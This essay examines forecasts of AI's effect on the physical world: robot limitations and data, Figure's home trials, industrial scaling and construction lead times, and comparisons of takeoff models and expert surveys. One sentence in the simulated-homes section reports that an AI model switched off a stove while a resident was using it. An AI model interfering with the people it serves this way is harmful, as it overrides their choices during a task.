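Unlike the real world, many simulators pause while the model computes its next action. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study of eight models in which the share of difficult routes that robots completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7% when the simulation kept running, and collisions rose twelvefold. In a test on a real robot, the work took about 100 times as long as a person would need, mostly because the robot was waiting for the model's output. Faster models would remove much of that delay, so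 better AI software could fix this weakness directly.

### Touch, heat and wear

Cameras don't show how heavy, slippery or flexible an object is, or how hard a gripper is pressing on it. People sense these things by touch and correct their grip within tens of milliseconds. A better model can interpret touch signals only if the robot has touch sensors. Figure's Helix 02 relies on fingertip sensors and palm cameras that the company had to build into a new generation of its robot.

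A robot's body also changes as it works. Over several hours its motors heat up and its battery voltage sags, so the same command produces a weaker or later movement. Some motors cut out when they overheat and stay off until someone restarts them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a simulation experiment in which researchers changed only hardware and setup details, such as camera mounting, motor strength and gripper pads. Under the most severe changes, the average success rate of eight trained controllers fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

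Software could learn to compensate for a worn motor, and an AI engineer could design a better one, but someone would still have to build it and find out how long it lasts. If a robot hand has to survive ten million grips, testing one hand at one grip per second takes nearly four months. Engineers can test many hands at once or overload them to speed up wear, but they can't be sure that overloading wears out a hand the same way ordinary use does.

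### Where robots get their data

Robot data used to come mostly from people operating robots by hand. For the DROID dataset, 50 people on three continents spent twelve months collecting 76,000 recordings, totaling about 350 hours. Simulation adds to the supply. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 2,500 simulated kitchens with more than 600 hours of human demonstrations and over 1,600 hours of computer-generated ones. Simulators model rigid objects well but are much less accurate for cloth, liquids and some kinds of contact.

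Figure is trying to get around the shortage of robot data by collecting video of people's everyday activities from a phone app and wearable cameras. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the programme has more than 86,000 active contributors a week and adds about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, 350 hours arrive every ten minutes. Comparing hours alone overstates the video's value, because video records no contact forces and shows human hands instead of the robot's own. Still, a supply that large makes it hard to argue that robots will always lack data.

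### Unfamiliar homes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, was generalisation, meaning doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Figure tested generalisation in September 2026 by taking its robots to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data.

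Figure tested robots on tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy, and fold each towel within three minutes so that the corners nearly met. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

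An otherwise identical model that hadn't first learned from Figure's videos succeeded in only about 9% of trials. Figure trained this system from scratch on its own data rather than starting from a language model, so the improvement came from records of people doing physical work, as Reed would expect. The RoboDojo results show that broad knowledge also helps, so the two kinds of learning may complement each other.

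Figure had already trained the robots on the same three chores in other places, which made the test less demanding. The company also ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results haven't been independently peer reviewed. If a robot has a 56% chance of completing each chore and the chances are independent, it will finish three in a row about 18% of the time.

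In simulated tests, performance depends heavily on the setting. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 model passed 42% of tasks across ten additional homes, compared with 60% of the corresponding tasks in the main test house. In seven of the eight additional homes where researchers tried the cooking task, the model switched off the stove while a resident was using it. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), four trained controllers scored 94% to 98% on an older tabletop benchmark but 36% to 50% on simulated kitchen tasks.

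### Robots already at work

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counted 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The IFR also reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, and forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. At 9% growth a year, the number of robots would double about every eight years.

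Humanoid robots are still rare. Companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or companies that use them to collect training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 each. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) says that most applications remain specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

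The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding over about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. The work was useful, but it was a single repetitive task, and BMW installed extra safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless network to accommodate the robot.

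Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which means shipments would double roughly every 13 months. A small industry can grow that fast because it can buy motors, metal and chips from much larger industries, but those industries couldn't all grow that fast by buying from still larger ones.

### From better software to more factories

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops that could make AI more powerful. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and the chip-production loop last. The delay is also shortest in the software loop, which has to wait for a new model to be trained, and longest in the chip-production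 loop, which has to wait for new factories to be built.

The loops can reinforce one another. Suppose that doubling research effort brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for software progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. If doubling the effort on chip design also brings 0.4 doublings of chip performance, the total is 1.2 and progress could accelerate, though each round would have to wait for manufacturers to make the new chips. If the total were still below 1, expanding chip production might raise it above the threshold. The AI Futures Model leaves out these hardware loops.

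The same process could spread to mines, power stations and ordinary factories. *The industrial explosion* divides this expansion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automated factories build copies of themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

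Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses standard data on US industry to reach a similar estimate, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

Full automation makes such growth possible because robots are both equipment and workers. Today, a country that doubles its machines doesn't double its output, because it still has the same number of people to run them. Robots that build robots remove that limit. Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for this kind of self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software. Software progress depends on finding new ideas, whereas factories can keep doubling without them as long as they have materials, energy and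 space.

### Ten doublings

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| Time for each doubling | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 8 years (industrial robots now) | 80 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 year at first, then 20% less each time | 4.5 years |
| 2 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | 10 weeks |

The row with shrinking times is based on Wright's law, the observation that the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If the time needed to double industry also fell by 20% with every doubling (an invented but not unreasonable figure), the ninth doubling would take about two months and would start with industry at 256 times its original size. But Wright's law is about costs, and a factory can get much cheaper without getting much quicker to build.

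Construction time is the step that would have to change most for industry to go from doubling every year to doubling every two months. If L is the time needed to build a factory and get it running, and D is the doubling time, then

capacity under construction / capacity in operation = 2^(L/D) − 1

With a one-year building time and a one-year doubling time, industry must always have as much capacity under construction as in operation, a ratio of 1. If the doubling time falls to two months and the building time stays at a year, the ratio rises to 63.

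| Time to build a factory | Ratio if industry doubles every year | Ratio if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1 | 63 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4,095 |
| 4.5 years | 22 | 134 million |

Existing factories have to supply the parts for everything under construction, so high ratios of construction to existing capacity are impossible in practice. Doubling every two months would require new plants to go from an empty site to full production in about two months. Factories would also have to make a complete set of their own equipment about that quickly. Robots that work day and night could help a great deal with both, but excavation, deliveries, concrete hardening and test runs would all have to fit into the same two months.

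### Chip plants and data centres

Computing hardware is a useful test because companies already have very strong incentives to build it quickly. Epoch AI estimated the lead times for this hardware around mid-2025.

| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant for it | 2 to 3 years |
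| Greatly upgrading an existing chip plant | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a chip plant takes about two years, mainly because the machines that make advanced chips come largely from one Dutch company, ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Engineers then have to install the machines and adjust the process until most of the chips work. Constructing a new plant takes around three years, and permits and preparation can add more. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power lengthens lead times by about a year, because companies run out of existing capacity to buy and have to build more.

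If new plants have a lead time of four and a half years, chip production can double every year only if the industry has 22 times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Upgrading existing plants lowers the ratio to 3, though plants eventually run out of room. Chip production is therefore likely to respond slowly to automated AI research at first, even if AI designs better chips within weeks.

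But these lead times reflect how much speed people have been willing to pay for. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size would typically have taken up to two years. It put the computers in a disused factory and bought chips that suppliers could already make, so the case is better evidence that data centres can be assembled quickly than that the whole supply chain can expand quickly. Epoch AI accepts that robots, better project designs or a government crash programme could shorten the other steps, but doesn't expect this to remove the delay.

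### Materials, energy, permits and suppliers

Limited energy is a weak objection to the start of an industrial explosion but a much stronger one to its later stages. Four doublings of today's roughly 5 million industrial robots would bring the total to 80 million. If each used 500 watts on average, they would need only about 1% of the electricity the world now generates. A thousandfold increase, to about 5 billion robots, would require around three quarters of it, without counting the energy needed to make them.

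Materials follow the same pattern, except that a shortage of one metal can limit production of everything that contains it. Robots could open new mines, and engineers can often substitute another material, but both take time. A substitute may also need a new design and new tests.

Permits take years in some countries. US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to matter less for AI in the current political climate. Governments can change these rules much faster than engineers can redesign a chip plant. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, perhaps because they can more easily override local objections.

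Supply chains are the hardest of these problems to get around, because a factory that copies itself has to obtain thousands of different parts. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* mentions a UBTech factory in China where humanoid robots assemble other humanoids. Assembly is the last step, and unless robots also make the motors, bearings, batteries and chips, the factory can't grow faster than its suppliers. Tesla has the same problem with its Optimus robot. Elon Musk says nearly all of the robot's components are new and have no existing supply chain, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

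A reader of *The industrial explosion* on LessWrong suggested biological robots as a way around this. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, so rapid self-reproduction is possible in nature. But flies need rich food that other organisms have already made, and nobody knows how to turn a swarm of them into something that can build a chip plant. The example is therefore stronger evidence about what is physically possible than about what an AI could organise within a few years.

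### People directed by AI

AI might increase factory production before capable robots are available. *The industrial explosion* starts its scenario with human workers because they already have what robots lack, including sensitive hands that heal and long experience of cluttered rooms. An AI watching through a headset could tell a new electrician which wire to connect next and catch mistakes immediately. It could also plan deliveries to keep crews from standing idle. If AI had taken over much office work, many former office workers might also be looking for jobs.

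Even so, a tenfold increase in output is a lot to expect from better direction. If the number of people in physical work doubled, each would have to produce five times as much as a worker does now. Running factories day and night would raise output per machine but not output per worker, because three shifts need three times the staff. Much of the fivefold gain would have to come from better equipment, which would have to be built first.

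Instructions are also a poor substitute for manual skill. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, AI help didn't significantly improve novices' success at practical tasks. Newer models are much better at watching and correcting people, and packing boxes is easier to learn than laboratory work, but a new welder or surgeon would still need practice. Workers might also refuse to have a camera and an AI supervisor with them all day, or demand much higher pay.

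Their work could still bring useful robots closer, since the headsets would record the kind of video that Figure now collects from volunteers, along with the AI's instructions and the results. But the number of workers can't double every year. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. A tenfold increase in workers would provide only 3.3 of them, and the rest would have to come from machines.

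## What forecasting models and surveys assume about each step

Few forecasts of advanced AI cover all seven premises. The table compares six forecasts. Three are the takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, the later AI Futures Model, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The other three take different approaches. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates automation and investment across the world economy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) covers only AI research.

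"Modelled" means the step has its own equation or data in the forecast. "Assumed" means the forecasters took the step for granted, used a single guess for it, or built it into a definition.

| Forecast | End point | Domain transfer | Reliability | Experiments | Robots and manufacturing | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Assumed | Assumed | Modelled for AI and chips, left out elsewhere | Chips modelled, robots left out | Assumed |
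| Epoch AI (GATE) | Automation of all work | Assumed | Assumed | Left out | Chips modelled, robots assumed | Mostly left out |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Superintelligence | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed for AI, left out elsewhere | Left out | Left out |
| Davidson and Houlden | Years of AI progress packed into one | Assumed | Assumed | Modelled for AI, left out elsewhere | Left out | Left out |
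| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Assumed | Modelled for coding, assumed elsewhere | Modelled for AI, left out elsewhere | Chip supply assumed, robots left out | Left out |
| METR | 99% automation of AI research | Left out | Assumed | Modelled for AI, left out elsewhere | Chip supply assumed, robots left out | Left out |

None of the six forecasts includes a model of domain transfer. METR's doesn't need one because it stops at AI research, but the other five depend on such transfer.

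### One scale for every cognitive task

Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He also counted the mental parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber processing what they see.

He put all these tasks on one scale of effective compute. His best guess was that AI trained with 10³² calculations, using 2020 algorithms, could perform 20% of the tasks, and that AI trained with 10³⁶ could perform all of them. On this scale, more effective compute always means a broader system, so a company cannot end up with a model that is excellent at AI research but very bad at law.

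The model allows AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than other work. For example, when AI can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, it might already do 40% of those in AI and chip research. Davidson found that this head start speeds up the rest of the transition, because automated research raises the single scale on which everything else in the model depends. Reed would interpret the same head start as a sign that other fields lack the data that software has. The two interpretations differ only on whether better algorithms help equally in every field, which the model assumes by using a single scale.

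Davidson called the ten-thousandfold gap between 10³² and 10³⁶ very uncertain, and considered anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible. He based it on several weak clues:

- **Earlier models.** OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold.
- **Brains.** Studies suggest that people with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher. Extrapolating "heroically", as he put it, he got a gap of about a hundredfold.
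- **Long tasks.** If short exercises are enough to teach AI 20% of tasks but the rest need practice on tasks that last months, the gap could exceed 100,000-fold.

The comparison with brains is the most doubtful for this purpose. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single scale suits them fairly well. Current AI models' abilities vary much more from one kind of task to another.

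Davidson first estimated how long crossing the gap would take if AI contributed nothing to research. Effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and the crossing would take about eight years. Adding automation and a fuller account of investment reduced the estimate to five years. When he ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

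### What "readily" leaves out

Davidson used "readily" to mean that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The definition also covers reliability, since a system that needs constant checking would rarely be profitable. But AI could pass the 100% mark before any law firm or hospital had adapted its work.

He expects AI's actual effects to grow more slowly than what it could do. The main exception is AI well beyond human level, which might remove the delays itself. He doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because neither deals directly with the public.

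In Davidson's model, machines and equipment perform a fixed share of the work, which neither people nor AI can take over. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. A shortage of equipment therefore limits what the economy produces but barely delays the model's end point, which is defined only by cognitive ability and the computing power to use it. Davidson leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI and chips, so the model doesn't cover drug trials or materials testing.

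In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superhuman at research first and at other kinds of work later. Davidson's model instead has AI match people at all cognitive tasks first, and he expects it to surpass them by a wide margin in less than another year. Because the fastest progress in his model starts after AI can already do all these tasks, a shortage of training data for law or management would delay the explosion. In *AI 2027*, it would delay only the last stage.

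His median date for full automation was 2043. Lowering his median guess at the computation required from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ moved that date to 2033. The AI Futures Project, which gives the model's original date as 2040, reports that newer data on chips and algorithms move it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The revision is based on faster growth in effective compute, and the assumption that broad capability follows from that growth hasn't changed.

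### A whole economy, with AI in place of hands

Epoch AI built GATE to help economists and AI researchers understand each other's forecasts. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with claims that it could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

In GATE, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of all work, which raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that give people the most benefit from consumption over time.

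In Epoch AI's GATE model, the share of work that AI can do stays at zero until training reaches a certain size. It then rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute until AI can do everything. With the default settings, the largest training run must grow by nearly 11 orders of magnitude from its size at the start of 2025 before AI can do every task, and AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks over the last six of those. The model's guide doesn't specify which tasks come first, so GATE can't show whether AI masters software before law, or law before plumbing.

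GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace a person at any task, including manual work. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably need robots and other equipment for manual work. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that separating manual from cognitive tasks would be highly speculative because there are no good measurements of the value of physical work or of how robots would produce it.

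Chip production, on the other hand, gets its own equation. If c is the number of chips added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings make each new chip more expensive by a factor of

((2c + 1)⁴ − 1) / 8c

Adding 10% to the stock in a year raises the cost per chip by about a third. Adding 100% raises it tenfold, and adding 200% raises it 39-fold. This is a reasonable way to represent factories that take years to build, but it means a rich enough planner can always buy more chips, while a real company might have to wait for ASML to deliver a machine.

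GATE includes two extreme cases for workers whose jobs AI takes over, one in which they all move to other tasks at once and one in which none ever do. It doesn't account for regulations that would keep AI from acting as a lawyer or judge, or for the collection of training data. *GATE* notes that a lack of training data could make its automation dates too early, especially for tasks that require physical experiments.

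In GATE, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% during the years of automation, and investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output. On the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts found the default scenario's 23% growth in 2027 hard to take seriously. Epoch AI itself calls some of the results unrealistic, such as the immediate diversion of nearly $20 trillion a year to AI development, and recommends reading them as a description of how the model's parts interact. But GATE also understates growth in one respect, because it leaves out progress in technology other than AI.

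An optional setting lets a user cap the share of tasks that AI can ever do, which could give a rough idea of how much the missing robots matter. Setting the cap at the share of work that needs no physical labor would show an economy with excellent office AI and no useful robots. However, the user would have to supply that share and couldn't have the robots arrive ten years later.

### A forecast that stops at AI research

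Kwa wanted something simpler than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight. Apart from a correction for ideas becoming harder to find, software improves at a rate proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is the labour of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human effort.

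The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/X)^v)

X is effective compute, E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly further growth automates more of them. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. With his range for v, going from half of the tasks to 99% takes between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032.

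Research output rises 300 to 3,000 times by 2035 in Kwa's simulations, mostly because computing power keeps growing. Automation contributes less, because his values for α run from about 0.1 to 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster. He assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast therefore depends on chip plants and power stations keeping up with that growth, even though it concerns only software research.

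Kwa describes most of his inputs as educated guesses and says he spent about 15 hours on the model. He can't easily test it against the past, because AI did little of the research before 2025. He deliberately chose several pessimistic assumptions, including that AI never does all of the work. He also left out any separate improvement in research taste, which could speed up progress.

METR's note predicts when AI will automate AI research, but explicitly makes no prediction about how quickly superintelligence would follow or how the wider economy would respond. Kwa calls the resulting gains "clearly transformative AI", and thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. "Transformative" is his judgement of what such large gains would mean. The model's equations don't represent lawyers, laboratories or factories,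 so anyone who cites 2032 as a date for superintelligence has to justify the remaining steps separately.

### Asking forecasters about the consequences

A small survey from August 2025 comes closer to testing those remaining steps. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

The forecasters first gave the chance that AI progress would become three times faster, defined as effective compute growing in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then gave the chance of several extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

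| Median forecast | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outperforms human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The condition about month-long research projects removed most of the disagreement over acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their answer. The experts' median hardly moved, perhaps because many of them already expected AI to reach that level. Assuming success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference to either group's forecasts. On the condition that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50%, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

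The two groups' estimates for the extreme events did not converge when they supposed that the acceleration had happened. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but from very different starting points. If both had tripled their estimates, for instance, 0.4% would have become 1.2% and 20% would have become 60%.

In the written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, had arrived. They expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

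When they heard about faster AI research, the experts assumed that the gains would transfer to other fields, but some superforecasters didn't. The groups also disagreed about the later steps, which involve factories, power stations and institutions. Doubling world energy use in a year is a demanding test of those steps because people or robots would have to build an enormous amount of equipment. Energy use might barely change even if an AI had surpassed every lawyer and scientist.

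METR calls the results suggestive, and the sample is too small for them to be more than that. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so it can move noticeably if one person changes their answer. The experts were also not a representative sample of AI researchers, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed. This might have changed the answers about acceleration, though METR used a different measure and the speedup was less than threefold.

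### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Larger surveys show how much a forecast date can depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. AI Futures Project reports that the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should also be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't easily explain the extra 69 years either, because the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The word "occupation" may have made respondents think of whole jobs, including the manual work, odd cases and responsibility that a list of tasks doesn't bring to mind. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents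 gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. Because the answers are so inconsistent, neither 2047 nor 2116 precisely summarizes what AI researchers believe.

FRI's newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI more narrowly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The experts' median probability that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%.

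Median dates look earlier when they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their unconditional median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not, would be later.

The forecasting website Metaculus uses lists of tests instead. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass four:

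- hold a typed conversation well enough to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score 90% on questions that need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of American students on a school mathematics exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play

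To count as "general" AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer expert questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body. In July 2026, forecasters on the site gave dates of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI.

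| Definition | Breadth required | Physical work | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, tasks | Every task | Yes | 2047 |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Every occupation | Yes | 2116 |
| FRI, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at a high standard | No | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | Four harder tests | One model car | 2032 |

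The Metaculus definition includes a robotic task and FRI's doesn't, yet the Metaculus date is 18 years earlier than the FRI experts' date. Assembling one model car is apparently much easier for AI than doing every non-physical occupation. The Metaculus tests are also clear, checkable goals that companies can train for, whereas FRI's definition includes the work of managers, therapists and diplomats. None of these definitions requires anyone to have adopted the AI.

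Definitions of "superintelligence" also vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the word for AI more capable than large organisations of people. AI Futures Project sets an easier standard, comparing superintelligence with the best individual professionals. The DeepMind report explicitly excludes forecasts of robotics and legal limits.

### Extrapolating what customers pay

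A forecast based on revenue includes adoption, because customers pay only for AI they have started to use. AI Futures Project describes the simplest version, which extends recent revenue growth. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the whole world's output, around the end of 2031.

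The projected date depends heavily on the period used for the extrapolation. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in the first months of 2026, it would equal the world's present output in early 2028. He presents this as a naive extrapolation from a very short period.

The method assumes that later customers, such as hospitals and builders, will be as easy to win as software companies were. AI also can't earn most of the money people now spend on houses, food and transport until machines can do the physical work.

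### Different end points or different beliefs

To find out how much of the disagreement over dates comes from definitions, it helps to compare forecasts in which only one thing changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general to general AI | Metaculus as the source of the forecasts | 4 years |
| "Every task" to "every occupation" | The survey | 69 years |
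| Experts to superforecasters | FRI's definition of AGI | 3 years |
| Computation needed for full automation | Davidson's model and end point | About 10 years |
| Whether doublings of the time horizon get easier | The AI Futures Model's date for automated coding | Up to 21 years |

The last figure comes from METR, where Kwa points out that changing this one parameter can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Beliefs about the first premise can therefore shift a forecast by 21 years, more than the 18 years between Metaculus's date for general AI and FRI's date for AGI. People who agree on the end point can be decades apart before they consider law, medicine or robots.

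The modellers in the first table probably disagree mostly about these early steps, since their models cover little else. They argue about how fast algorithms improve, how much computing power experiments need and how good AI's research taste will become. They disagree much less about transfer, because nearly all of them assume it.

Definitions matter more when comparing a modeller's date with a survey's. METR's 2032 and the FRI experts' 2050 don't contradict each other, because AI could do 99% of AI research in 2032 and take another 18 years to surpass good professionals in every non-physical occupation. Someone who expects both dates to hold believes that transfer is slow, while someone who accepts 2032 but expects the second milestone within a year believes that it is fast. Readers can't tell from the two dates alone which view the forecasters had in mind.

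Definitions explain less of the disagreement about social effects. In the METR and FRI survey, experts and superforecasters considered the same events, but the experts' median probabilities were more than 36 times as high. Part of that gap comes from different views of what faster AI research implies, but much of it seems to come from disagreement about how quickly the physical world and institutions would respond.

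Forecasters also have a better record on the early steps. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a review that found predictions for 2025 were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. Wiblin lists the gap between clean, well-specified tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

A better survey would ask the same people to date each step, assuming the previous one had happened. They could first say when AI will do all AI research, then how many years later it will outperform good lawyers and doctors, how many more years it will take for most firms and hospitals to rely on it, and when robots will do most physical work. The answers might show that two people who both said "2040" for a transformed economy disagree about every step before it.
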